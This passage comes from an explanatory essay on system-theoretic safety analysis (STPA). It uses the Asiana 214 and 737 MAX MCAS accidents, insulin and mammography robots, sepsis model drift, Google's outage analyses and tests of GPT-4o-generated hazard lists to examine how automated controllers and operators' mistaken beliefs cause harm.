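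A smaller change would be to let the wake-up feature work in HOLD, as Thomas and Malmquist recommend. It would have started to add thrust at 124 knots, 8 below the reference landing speed, so the pilot would have been wrong about what the autothrottle was doing only between 137 and 124 knots. Cox writes that the feature would have brought the speed back to 137, but on this flight it would have had little time to do so, because the speed fell through 124 knots when the aircraft was somewhere between 219 and about 90 feet.

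Thomas and Malmquist made 25 recommendations, and Thomas noted in his 2018 slides that most of them do not appear among the NTSB's. He named only one exception, a warning for an aircraft that is both low and slow, but both sets of recommendations also include better autothrottle training and more flying by hand. Thomas and Malmquist's design suggestions went further than the NTSB's. For example, they suggested that the autothrottle should not go into HOLD by itself when a pilot pulls the levers back in this mode, and that the cockpit should show when low-speed protection is available.

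A better display helps only if the pilot looks at it. Rushby tested this remedy on his autopilot by adding a forgetful pilot, who sometimes misremembers whether the capture is armed, and a light that is on whenever it is armed. Murφ found no surprises if the pilot checked the light before every action. But the crew of flight 214 did not see the correct HOLD label in front of them. Rushby's test also checked whether the pilot's mental model matched the autopilot only after the pilot had acted. It would therefore miss a pilot who forgets that the autothrottle is in HOLD and causes harm by leaving the levers alone.

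Changing the design seems better than training for a mismatch that many pilots share. A design change works for every pilot on every flight, while training has to reach each pilot and be remembered until a rare event occurs. The designers should run the comparison again after each change, since a repair can create a new surprise. Training is more useful as a defence against mismatches that nobody has found yet. Cox argues that the crew could have landed safely if they had pushed the thrust up to its normal setting at 500 feet, regardless of why it was low. Pilots can practise that response without knowing every exception in the software. They still have to notice that something is wrong, and Bramble warned that practice and training do little to stop people from neglecting what they think a machine is monitoring.

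### Someone has to write down the operator's model

The formal comparison depends on a description of what the operator believes, which nobody can observe directly. Rushby says the analyst needs only a plausible belief, not the exact belief of any one person. Training material is a good source, and Rushby also suggests simplifying it as people do, by leaving out the parts they rarely use.

This would probably have worked for HOLD. Asiana's slides left out the exception, so an analyst who built the pilot's model from them would have left it out too, and the software would have found the sequence that leads to idle thrust and falling speed. Rushby also suggests running the model that suits one aircraft against another, to see what pilots need to learn when they change types. The Asiana pilot had moved to the 777 after about six years as a captain on the Airbus A320.

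The belief about the flight directors would have been much harder to find. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both off and then turning the instructor's side back on, and Boeing's manuals did not mention it. An analyst at Boeing who worked from those manuals would have had no reason to consider that a pilot might think both switches were off when one was still on. To learn about the habit, the analyst would have had to watch airline crews fly or ask them how they do it.

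A complete description of a pilot's beliefs would not include whether the pilot recalls the right one under pressure or has attention to spare for the display, and Rushby acknowledges that his method covers neither. For flight 214, his method could have shown that a pilot was likely to expect thrust that would not come, but not that three pilots would take so long to notice its absence.

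## When the automated controller is the one that is wrong

Rushby's method looks for places where a pilot's beliefs differ from how a machine works. The machine's model of the world can also be wrong. Software gives unsafe commands for much the same reasons as people do: an input is false or missing, the software keeps no record of something important, or it follows a rule that is safe only while its designers' assumptions hold. A stored touchdown signal caused such an error in the Mars Polar Lander's software. All three causes were present on the Boeing 737 MAX.

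Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. In both cases, software pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

### One sensor and a repeated command

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at a high angle of attack they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would handle like the older model and pilots could switch without simulator training. MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

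According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight. One activation could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. Pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

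In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is "MCAS provides nose-down trim when the angle of attack is normal." On the Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Mechanics had fitted it the day before, and a repair workshop had most likely miscalibrated it. The test after installation should have exposed the error. The engineer reported a satisfactory result, but the photographs he offered as proof showed a different aircraft. The right sensor worked, but MCAS did not use it on that flight, so for MCAS this was a class 2 scenario (inadequate input).

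The false reading explains the first nose-down command, but the repeated commands came from the design of MCAS. It did not limit the stabiliser's total movement over several activations, so two full activations without correction could move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. Its restart rule was safe only if the angle of attack was actually high, or if pilots fully reversed its trim each time.

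The Lion Air captain did roughly that for more than five minutes, then asked the first officer to take over. The table shows what followed. A lower trim figure means the stabiliser is pushing the nose further down.

| Local time | Trim command | Trim afterwards (units) | First officer's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | Automatic, nose down for 8 seconds | 3.4 (from 5.4) | – |
| 06:31:08 | First officer, nose up for 1 second | 3.5 | – |
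| 06:31:15 | Automatic, nose down for about 3 seconds, then first officer, nose up for 1 second | 2.9 | 65 pounds |
| 06:31:19 | First officer, nose up for 4 seconds | 3.4 | – |
| 06:31:27 | Automatic, nose down for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 06:31:36 | First officer, nose up for 2 seconds | 1.3 | – |
| 06:31:43 | Automatic, nose down for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |
| 06:31:46 | First officer, nose up for 2 seconds | – | – |

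In total, the automatic system trimmed nose down for about 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose up for 10 seconds. The aircraft was soon falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute, and the recording ended at 06:31:54. The first officer had spent much of the flight on a checklist and the radio, and may not have known how much the captain had been trimming.

On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59.2 degrees higher than the right sensor's. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the resulting nose-down commands as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB said that the sensor's vane had come off after hitting something, most likely a bird,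 and objected that the Ethiopian report left out the evidence for this.

Detecting the two faults would have required different checks. An airliner does not climb at an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees, so software could have rejected that reading without comparing it with the other sensor's. The Lion Air sensor gave believable readings, such as 18 degrees when the other sensor showed minus 3, so only a comparison of the two would have exposed the fault.

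### What the pilots could tell

The Lion Air pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS. Boeing had proposed leaving it out in March 2016, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, crews would not normally encounter it, and existing procedures covered any malfunction.

Pilots who knew earlier 737s also believed that pulling back on the control column would interrupt electric nose-down trim, as it does on those aircraft. Boeing had to disable this feature while MCAS was operating, so pulling back, the most natural reaction to a dropping nose, did not stop the stabiliser.

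The "AOA DISAGREE" alert, which appears when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, could have pointed the Lion Air crew to the fault. Boeing had intended it for every MAX, but it did not work on most of them because the software made it depend on an optional display. The crew instead had to work from the symptoms. The captain's column shook from lift-off to warn of a stall. Messages showed that the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings differed, and a light indicated a problem with the pressure that gives the controls their feel. The same sensor caused all of these warnings, but none of them identified it.

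The captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which was a reasonable response to those messages. The first officer took more than a minute to find it and was still working through it minutes later, while air traffic control kept giving him new headings. The instruction to use the cutout switches, which disconnect the trim motor, is only in a different checklist, the one for a runaway stabiliser.

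Even a pilot who knew that checklist well might not have thought of it. A typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed, and it stayed off for five seconds afterwards. The 737 also has an older system that moves the trim automatically in normal flight. A wheel in the cockpit turns with the stabiliser, but the noise of the shaking column may have drowned out the sound of the wheel.

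A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. After 12 activations, they used the cutout switches and landed safely. The captain then reported the speed and altitude messages and the pressure light, but not the shaking column or the use of the cutout switches. Without those details, the airline's duty manager treated the flight as an ordinary technical problem, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

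Missing information explains the Ethiopian accident less well. The NTSB notes that Boeing had told all 737 MAX operators about MCAS four months earlier. An FAA directive of 7 November 2018 instructed pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently set them to cutout after MCAS activated a second time. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose down, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, which suggests that the switches were back on. The pilots may have wanted the motor to relieve the load. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

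### What Boeing expected of pilots

Boeing was also a controller, since its decisions shaped the design and it got feedback from analyses and simulator tests. It rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second lowest of four levels. That rating did not require a fault tree or a failure modes and effects analysis, and allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor.

The rating depended on assumptions about pilots, which Boeing had based on FAA guidance. The table compares them with the Lion Air flights.

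| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise unintended trim | The crew on the evening before took 3 minutes 40 seconds, and the accident crew never identified it |
| Pilots respond within three seconds | The accident captain pulled the column in under two seconds, but did not use the trim switches until ten seconds into the first activation |
| Pilots promptly trim away the extra force | The captain mostly did, but the first officer did not |
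| Pilots can hold the aircraft with the column alone | The force reached 103 pounds, and the regulations allow 75 |
| Pilots follow the memorised runaway procedure | The accident crew worked on the airspeed checklist |

Three seconds was a fair estimate of how quickly a pilot would pull back on the controls, but working out what is wrong takes longer.

Boeing's simulator tests could not show how pilots would respond to several problems at once. According to the NTSB, the engineers moved the simulated stabiliser directly and watched how pilots responded. They did not simulate a false sensor reading, so the test pilots did not have the shaking column and conflicting airspeed readings that the accident crews faced along with the stabiliser movement.

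During development, Boeing also raised the limit on stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, after flight tests showed that MCAS needed more at low speed. Pilots reassessed the hazard in the simulator and Boeing kept the hazard rating, but those tests never included the full 2.5 degrees of movement. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and decided that several were no worse than one, because pilots would trim after each.

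The FAA's own feedback was incomplete. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the larger movement but did not update the safety assessment of the stabiliser, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the larger movement.

Statistics on how rarely the sensor gave false readings would have been reassuring, but they did not cover what MCAS would do when it received one. Boeing counted 25 false or unexpected stall warnings around take-off on 737s, most of them caused by these sensors, in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one in 9.6 million hours, far below the limit of one in 100,000 for a "major" hazard and close to the limit of about one in 10 million for the stricter "hazardous" level.

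If the rating had called for a failure modes and effects analysis, the analysts would probably have raised that question and identified the dependence on one sensor. They would have been less likely to question how pilots would react, because they would have worked from the same assumptions.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The main one for manufacturers is that they should consider every alert a fault would set off when they assume pilots will respond to it quickly and correctly. The NTSB also asked for better ways to test such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. It emphasised that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, so its report does not show how well the crews performed.

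Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once for each high reading, and a pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The disagreement alert now works on every aircraft, and pilots train for these faults in a simulator.

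Comparing the two sensors would by itself have prevented both accidents. Boeing had already added a similar check to some 737 autothrottles before the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951. With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which sensor is right, so it switches itself off. This is acceptable for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft without it, but some medical controllers cannot switch off as safely.

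### An insulin controller with a false estimate

For *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators about a hypothetical insulin pump for intensive care. The imagined patient is 68 and has type 2 diabetes and sepsis. In the most advanced version, a device in a central vein measures blood sugar continuously and the pump sets the insulin rate itself, within fixed limits. The pump also learns how much insulin this patient needs and adjusts the rate in advance.

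Interviewees in every group thought such technology could reduce errors, including errors in drug doses. A pump that programs itself from the prescription would indeed have avoided the fluorouracil nurse's mistake. But it needs a correct estimate of the patient's state, and that estimate can go wrong in ways that a simple invented rule makes clear:

insulin dose = (measured blood sugar − target) ÷ fall in blood sugar per unit of insulin

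Suppose the target is 7 mmol/L and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's blood sugar by 2. If the sensor shows 10 when the true value is 6, the pump gives 1.5 units. Blood sugar then falls to 3, which is dangerously low. As with MCAS, the controller calculated correctly from a false input.

An unreported meal causes harm more slowly. Suppose the reading of 11 is correct and the pump gives two units of insulin, which it predicts will lower blood sugar by 4. Meanwhile, an unrecorded meal raises blood sugar by 3, so it falls by only 1. If the pump updates its estimate from this result alone, it will calculate that one unit lowers blood sugar by 0.5, and its next dose will be four times too large. The software has no record of the meal, so it treats the meal's effect as a weaker response to insulin. A fixed limit would cap the dose but leave the estimate wrong. Real controllers can also reduce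 the risk by changing such estimates gradually.

In intensive care, an automated insulin pump can also act on outdated information. If staff stop a patient's tube feed for a scan and the pump keeps dosing as if the feed were still running, the patient gets too much insulin.

A nurse is supposed to be the safeguard, but in the simpler, automated version that Sujan and colleagues describe, the pump prompts the nurse to step in only when something in its data, such as a steroid prescription, could make the standard plan ineffective. It would therefore not prompt the nurse about a meal or drug missing from its data. If the pump showed staff its assumptions, such as "no food since 12:00", they could correct any that were wrong.

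Switching off an insulin pump isn't always safe either, since blood sugar may climb without insulin. Staff usually have more time to respond than the Lion Air pilots had, so if the sensor readings seem unreliable, the pump can hold a cautious rate, sound an alarm and display a prompt for a blood test, though someone still has to answer the alarm.

### A robot that holds the patient

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a research prototype at the University of York in which an automated controller moves two robotic arms to support people with limited upper-body strength during a mammogram. Radiographers cannot hold these patients because of the radiation. Heat sensors estimate the patient's posture, force sensors measure how hard the arms press, and software plans the movements for the radiographer to approve.

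The team analysed the robot with SHARD, and the radiographer and patient with STPA. In SHARD, analysts consider what would happen if each step were left out, happened when it should not, came too early or too late, or used a wrong value. Using STPA, the team found 35 unsafe control actions and rated 19 of them as high hazards. The table matches some of the scenarios from the two analyses.

| Stage | Robot | Radiographer or patient |
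|---|---|---|
| Finding the posture | Estimates it while the patient is still moving | The radiographer trusts the estimate and accepts it too soon |
| Planning the movement | Uses an old posture or the wrong units | The radiographer approves the plan without checking the safety margins |
| Moving the arms | Does not recognise a spoken "stop" | The patient is startled and moves, or cannot communicate discomfort |
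| Taking the X-ray | Allows the exposure before the patient and arms are still | The radiographer is in a hurry and does not check |
| Releasing the patient | Loosens the arms while the patient still relies on them | The patient thinks the session is over and moves too early |

These are possible scenarios, not observed accidents. They come from a model of the workflow and the judgement of clinicians, engineers and others.

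Comparing the rows reveals a weakness in the safeguards. One listed protection against the robot misjudging the posture is the radiographer's review, but the STPA results include a radiographer who accepts a bad estimate because they trust the automation too much. The two errors are likely to occur together, since a busy person would tend to approve a wrong estimate that looks plausible. An analyst who also applied STPA to the robot's own commands could have put both errors in one scenario.

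Stefanakos and colleagues did add requirements that rely less on people's vigilance. The robot must wait for a minimum period after any change of posture. The X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms. The design must also show when an automatic decision is only provisional. Clear signals matter most for patients, who would meet the robot only once every three years and could hardly learn how it behaves. The team accepts that these requirements depend on reliable sensors. If the software wrongly registers a stable posture, it treats one of the four conditions for the X-ray as met when it is not.

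Another new requirement is that the robot must go into a "low-force, low-rigidity safe posture" after a fault or interruption. Yet the SHARD analysis rates loosening the arms while a patient still relies on them as a high hazard. Going slack is safe only if something else is supporting the patient, and during an exposure no member of staff is close enough to help. The rule at the English chemical reactor, which froze all the controls after any fault, had the same flaw. Engineers could make MammoBot's response depend on how much weight the arms are carrying, which the force sensors already help to measure.

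### When a learned model goes out of date

An engineer could write MCAS's process model on half a page: the flaps, the autopilot, the speed, one angle and a timer. An analyst can read such a list and look for what is missing. In a machine-learning model, the learned information about patients is spread over a large set of numbers fitted to past records, and nobody wrote down the assumptions behind them, so the analyst has no such list to check.

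Those assumptions can stop being true even while every part of the system works. Suppose a hospital trains a sepsis model on records from years when doctors ordered a lactate test only for patients who looked very ill. Of every 1,000 patients, 100 had the test, and 40 of those had sepsis. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the model learned to flag everyone who had the test. The hospital then starts testing all patients with a fever. Now 500 of every 1,000 patients have the test, and 45 of those have sepsis, so the share of correct alerts drops from 40 to 9 per cent.

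The software has not changed and the test results are correct, but the model's conclusion from them is wrong. This is class 1 in Thomas's scheme. The Department of Veterans Affairs alert rules that relied on an old drug code went out of date in a similar way. Staff could search those rules for the code, but they cannot search a learned model for the assumption that only very ill patients have their lactate tested.

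Testing a model before its release does not protect against it becoming outdated later. Sujan and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers had evaluated most healthcare AI only on past data. The few studies in real use generally found that clinicians working with the software improved less than the earlier tests had suggested. This shortfall can have many causes besides outdated models, but it shows why hospitals have to keep measuring how well the software works in use.

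Measuring a model's accuracy takes time because someone has to establish the true diagnosis. If a model has been right in 90 per cent of cases, chance will move the figure by about 6 points either way in a sample of 100, and by about 3 points in a sample of 400. A hospital that confirms 20 diagnoses a week would therefore need about 20 weeks to distinguish a drop to 85 per cent from chance with reasonable confidence.

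Changes in the input appear much sooner. In the lactate example, the share of patients tested rises from 10 to 50 per cent, and a simple count would show this within days. But such counts also raise false alarms, because many changes in the input do no harm. They also miss cases in which the input looks the same but now means something different, for instance because a new treatment has changed which patients get worse. A hospital needs both kinds of monitoring, and someone with the authority to switch the model off.

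Retraining a model on recent records can introduce a new error. If doctors treat flagged patients early and most recover, the new records will make those patients look low-risk. A model trained on those records without information about the treatment may stop flagging patients who need early care. To prevent this, the hospital has to record what doctors did after each alert, and its engineers have to account for it when they retrain the model.

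## How well the analysis finds these causes

Once people know how an accident happened, its causes look easy to anticipate. Only a test of the method could show whether an analyst who had never heard of Air France 447 would have asked under what conditions the A330's stall warning stops.

### What a fair test would measure

In a fair test, several teams would receive the same design documents and the same number of hours. Researchers would assign STPA or an older method to each team at random, and judges who did not know the assignment would decide which of the causes were valid. The researchers could then measure:

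- how many valid causes the STPA teams found that the others missed, and the reverse
- how many causes of later accidents each team had missed
- how far teams with the same method agreed
- how much time the work took, including training.

Waiting for accidents could take years. Researchers could instead choose an obscure past accident and give the teams only documents from before it.

Agreement between teams also gives an idea of how much everyone missed. Suppose teams A and B each find 40 valid scenarios, and 20 of them are on both lists. Team B has then found half of Team A's scenarios. If the teams worked independently, B has probably found about half of all the scenarios there are, so

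total ≈ 40 × 40 ÷ 20 = 80

Together the two teams have found 60 causes, which leaves about 20 that neither has found. The true number of missed causes is probably higher, because obvious causes end up on both lists and inflate the overlap.

None of the evaluations described here followed this design or had several teams analyse one system independently. Most of the evidence comes from people who developed or use the method.

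### Comparisons with other methods

Harrington added eleven scenarios to an earlier six for one unsafe control action, but does not consider this a rigorous comparison. An analyst who returns to a single control action with more time would probably find more scenarios with any method. So a better test would have given another analyst the same amount of time without the templates.

Thomas's claim that his procedure found overlooked causes in every application has the same weakness. A fresh look at a complex system nearly always finds something new, so success every time does not show that the procedure was responsible. He lists 14 examples, in fields from nuclear power to car software, six of them MIT theses. He also says the procedure gives more consistent results that depend less on the analyst, but he gives no figures.

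*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises published comparisons of STPA with older methods. The older methods include fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP, in which a team asks what would happen if a quantity such as flow were too high, too low or reversed. The paper reports that many studies found STPA caught every cause the older methods did, as well as others. Four of the paper's five authors had also written one of those studies.

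Another comparison they cite, by Sulaman and colleagues, does not fit that summary well. It applied FMEA and STPA to a forward collision avoidance system for cars. STPA found more software errors, but FMEA found more component failures, and the researchers concluded that the methods complement each other. Part of the difference may come from how finely each method divides failures. Even so, a team that replaced FMEA with STPA might lose some detail about component failures.

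The causes of the accidents at Schiphol and San Francisco were more like software errors than broken parts, so this result favours STPA for causes of that kind. But Elizebeth and colleagues give no separate result for operators' mistaken beliefs, and an analyst who is good at finding software errors could still overlook what a pilot thinks the software does.

### Google's experience

Google first used STPA in 2020. Its engineers report, in an article for the computing association USENIX, that they have analysed some of the company's most complex systems. Each analysis took a few engineer-weeks, and together the analyses produced hundreds of scenarios. The engineers do not say how many of these scenarios Google's usual reviews would have found.

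One case involves both false and missing feedback. A program at Google lowers a service's quota of computing resources when the service consistently uses less than its allowance. In 2021 the program received a false usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could step in, but no engineer was notified. When the program applied the cut, a significant outage followed.

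When the engineers analysed this program with STPA, they quickly identified a false usage figure as a possible cause. They do not say whether they already knew about the outage, which would have made the cause much easier to find.

A case from Google Maps is better evidence, because the engineers had no incident to guide them. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes software that copies road closures from an outside supplier onto the map. The software compares each new list of closures with the previous one and sends only the changes. Suppose a closure of 25th Street first appears on Tuesday's list, but the command to add it to the map fails. On Wednesday the closure is on both lists, so the software finds no change and never resends the command, and the map still shows drivers an open street.

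Every component works as designed. The software treats the map as matching the previous list, and it receives no feedback from the map that could reveal a mismatch.

The analysis took 26 engineer-hours, and the team fixed the flaw before it caused an incident. Klein and colleagues compare this with the estimated months it would have taken to deal with the flaw if it had surfaced in use. Nobody tested whether an ordinary design review would also have found the flaw. It might well have, if a reviewer had asked what happens when a command to the map fails.

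Google's experience suggests that STPA is particularly good at exposing incomplete feedback. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that analysts frequently find missing or inadequate feedback when they introduce STPA to a new team. In one diagram with only four boxes, they immediately saw that a controller lacked information it needed to make decisions. Most developers design the command path thoughtfully but spend less time, if any, on the feedback path. Drawing both paths makes missing feedback easy to see, but a mistaken belief leaves no gap in the diagram, so the analyst has to think of it.

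Figures for the length of an analysis don't include the effort of learning the method. Google's three-day workshop filled up within a few days, but only about half of those registered came, and most who attended did not go on to analyse their own systems. In an earlier two-day course, seven participants modelled seven different systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice. According to Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the company is also adapting STPA to make it more practical for commercial software, so its figures may not apply to the full procedure.

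### Applications to AI and to new aircraft

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems. The lead author carried out the analyses. For a Dutch model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, the lead author used a published paper and a meeting with a developer. The sources were eight months of meetings with researchers for a system in Canada that learns how much insulin to give a person with diabetes, and interviews and a workshop for image generators that artists use for storyboards.

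Mistaken mental models among users and missing feedback between teams were recurring causes. A doctor who does not understand why the sepsis alarm sounded might order the wrong test. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected at another time, with no way to report problems back to that group.

These findings are weak evidence of how common such causes are. Looking for missing feedback and wrong mental models is part of STPA, so analysts will tend to find them in any system. The researchers did not apply another method to the same three systems. Doing so might have shown whether the causes were hard to find without STPA.

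A more distinctive result is that the sepsis alarm software effectively gives doctors commands if the hospital requires them to act on the alarm, even though the hospital calls the software decision support. An analyst who modeled it only as a source of advice would miss the unsafe commands it could give.

Elizebeth and colleagues' own analysis was much larger. They studied electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry a pilot and four to six passengers, using an example route from London Heliport to Silverstone. Experts from the UK's aviation regulator, air traffic control and other organisations reviewed the results.

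| Stage of the analysis | Number |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions identified | 317 |
| Unsafe control actions analysed for causes | 110 |
| Causes found | 377 |
| Requirements proposed to deal with them | 432 |
| High-priority requirements after removing duplicates | 124 |
| Of these, not covered by existing rules or procedures | 56 |

Several of the causes are forms of incomplete feedback. For example, an air traffic controller might clear an aircraft to fly on towards another that has left its planned route, because nothing alerts the controller to the deviation. The proposed remedy is an automatic alert when an aircraft's position, height or speed is not as expected. In another scenario, an aerodrome controller misreads information about the airspace because the format is unclear.

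The 56 gaps are more useful than a count of scenarios because a regulator can check each one against its rules. But a gap in the rules is not necessarily a danger. Some of the missing requirements are very general, such as a periodic performance review of the team that issues notices to pilots. Of the 56 gaps, 27 also apply to helicopters, which have flown for decades, so records of helicopter accidents and incidents could show whether these gaps have ever contributed to harm. Checking those records would test the analysis against real events with little effort.

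### Likely causes and merely possible ones

STPA produces scenarios without probabilities, so a team can't tell from the analysis how often, if ever, a plausible cause will arise. A convincing scenario can make a rare cause seem likely, and money spent on preventing it can't be spent on preventing a common one.

Defenders of the method can reply that the missing probabilities would often be worthless. A new kind of aircraft has no accident record, and there is no data on how often pilots will misunderstand a display that does not exist yet. Where figures exist, they may measure the wrong thing, as the statistics on false sensor readings did for the 737 MAX.

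The reply justifies leaving probabilities out of the search for causes, but it does not help a team decide which causes to deal with first. The team will rely on its own sense of what is likely. Measuring the conditions that a scenario depends on would partly solve this. Radar records, for instance, could show how often aircraft near London leave their planned routes, even though no electric aircraft has yet met an off-route aircraft there. A team can also make the easy changes without knowing how likely each scenario is. Klein and colleagues chart possible solutions by effort and impact, so likelihood matters mainly for the ones that take a lot of effort.

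### More scenarios than a team can handle

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. That many scenarios is a lot of work for a small team. Their calculation gives 16 scenarios per control action, so the number of scenarios would grow in proportion to the number of control actions, not exponentially as they warn.

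Thomas suggests looking for solutions to the broad scenarios before refining them. The researchers who studied the electric aircraft ranked the unsafe control actions and analysed only the top third. El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain the ranking method in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*.

Each unsafe control action gets a severity score from 1 to 20 for the worst loss it could cause. The analysts multiply this score by a weight from 1 to 6 for the controller's place in the hierarchy. The regulator gets 6 because its decisions affect everyone below it, and the pilot gets 1. The table shows three examples.

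| Unsafe control action | Severity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control gives a wrong clearance when other aircraft are close | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| The regulator issues a certificate too late for a scheduled flight | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| The pilot asks to land too late, while descending towards a busy aerodrome in poor visibility | 20 | 1 | 20 |

A late certificate, which loses the operator money and customers, therefore scores more than three times as high as a pilot's mistake that could kill everyone on board. Expert opinion makes up the other half of the ranking and partly corrects this, because the experts considered the pilot's late request far more urgent than the late certificate. El Badaoui and colleagues accept that a single weight for each controller may not reflect the effect of a particular command. The weighting gives too low a score to causes like those of Air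 France 447, where the pilot gave the unsafe commands.

The experts score each unsafe control action on five criteria, including how hard it is to detect and whether existing rules already deal with it. Two of the experts ranked one pair of actions in opposite orders. To reduce this subjectivity, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations in which each score varied at random by up to 10 per cent. The simulations show whether small changes would alter the ranking, but they cannot settle a disagreement, because a score of 3 varies only between 2.7 and 3.3 and never reaches the 2 that another expert might have given. Elizebeth and colleagues mention an alternative, having the experts discuss their scores as a group, which would at least reveal why they disagree.

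### Causes that arise only in operation

An analyst could not have learned of the Asiana pilots' flight-director habit from Boeing's manuals. Drawing on such cases, Harel (2026), in *STPD*, objects more generally to STPA's assumption that engineers can identify most hazardous scenarios during design. People change how they work, AI components change their behaviour, and parts of a system come to act on different models of the situation. The number of possible states also grows exponentially, so a system with 20 on-off settings has about a million combinations, too many to examine one by one.

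Harel proposes that designers define the situations in which a system is meant to operate and have software continuously check that all its parts are operating according to the same situation. If they are not, the system would suspend normal operation or go into a safe mode.

Harel gives the example of a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001. Somebody changed the battery in a GPS unit, and when the unit restarted, it replaced the target's coordinates with its own position. This happened in operation, but an analyst could have anticipated it during design by asking what the unit shows after a battery change, so the example supports more thorough design analysis at least as much as it supports continuous checks.

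The objection about the number of states is also weaker than it looks, because an analyst doesn't have to list every state. One unsafe control action, such as "the autothrottle does not add thrust when the aircraft is too slow", covers a great many of them. Harel's own solution also relies on designers, who would have to define the situations in advance. It would also need a safe mode that is actually safe, unlike the frozen controls at the English chemical reactor.

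Harel is right that some causes do not exist until people start using a system. Rismani and colleagues found the same with AI, where retraining, updates and new uses can outpace the safeguards. They recommend repeating the analysis throughout a system's life. Engineers can also turn the assumptions behind a scenario into checks. At Google, the mistaken quota cut was pending for weeks, and a message to the engineers responsible for the service would have given them time to cancel it. An airline could have its instructors report how crews use the flight directors, and pass those reports on to the manufacturer.

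### Language models as assistants

A language model can write scenarios much faster than a person. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the handbook's diagram of an aircraft braking system, along with lists of losses and hazards. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, then had people familiar with STPA rate the results.

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
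|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite earlier tests in which about half or fewer of the outputs were correct. In their own test, they gave the model more context than one of those studies did, including a picture of the whole control structure.

The near-perfect score for loss scenarios is misleading. The list of hazards included some from other systems in the handbook, such as a satellite that cannot collect data. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 concerned these hazards, and the raters marked all 22 as correct and useful. The researchers had defined a scenario as incorrect if it did not pertain to the system or its environment. By that definition, at most 27 of the 50 were correct and useful.

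The scenarios were also shallow. One reads, "Structural failure of aircraft wing results in loss of airframe integrity." It includes a broken part and a hazard, but no controller, belief or feedback. The other four published examples are similar, and none explains why a pilot or computer would give an unsafe command. The raters judged only the scenarios the model produced, so the test does not show how many important causes it missed. The researchers acknowledge that the handbook may have been in the model's training data.

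Language models can make the problem of volume worse because their output is cheap. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model helped them list 1,159 hazards for less than two dollars. A person who spent one minute on each would need more than 19 hours to read them. The researchers used the model, with some human supervision, to merge the hazards into 50, and then designed safeguards for three.

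Some of the 50 are not hazards in the handbook's sense. One of them, the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring performance and feedback, is a missing solution. An analyst who starts from it will probably add a dashboard without asking who needs to know what, or whether anyone will look at it.

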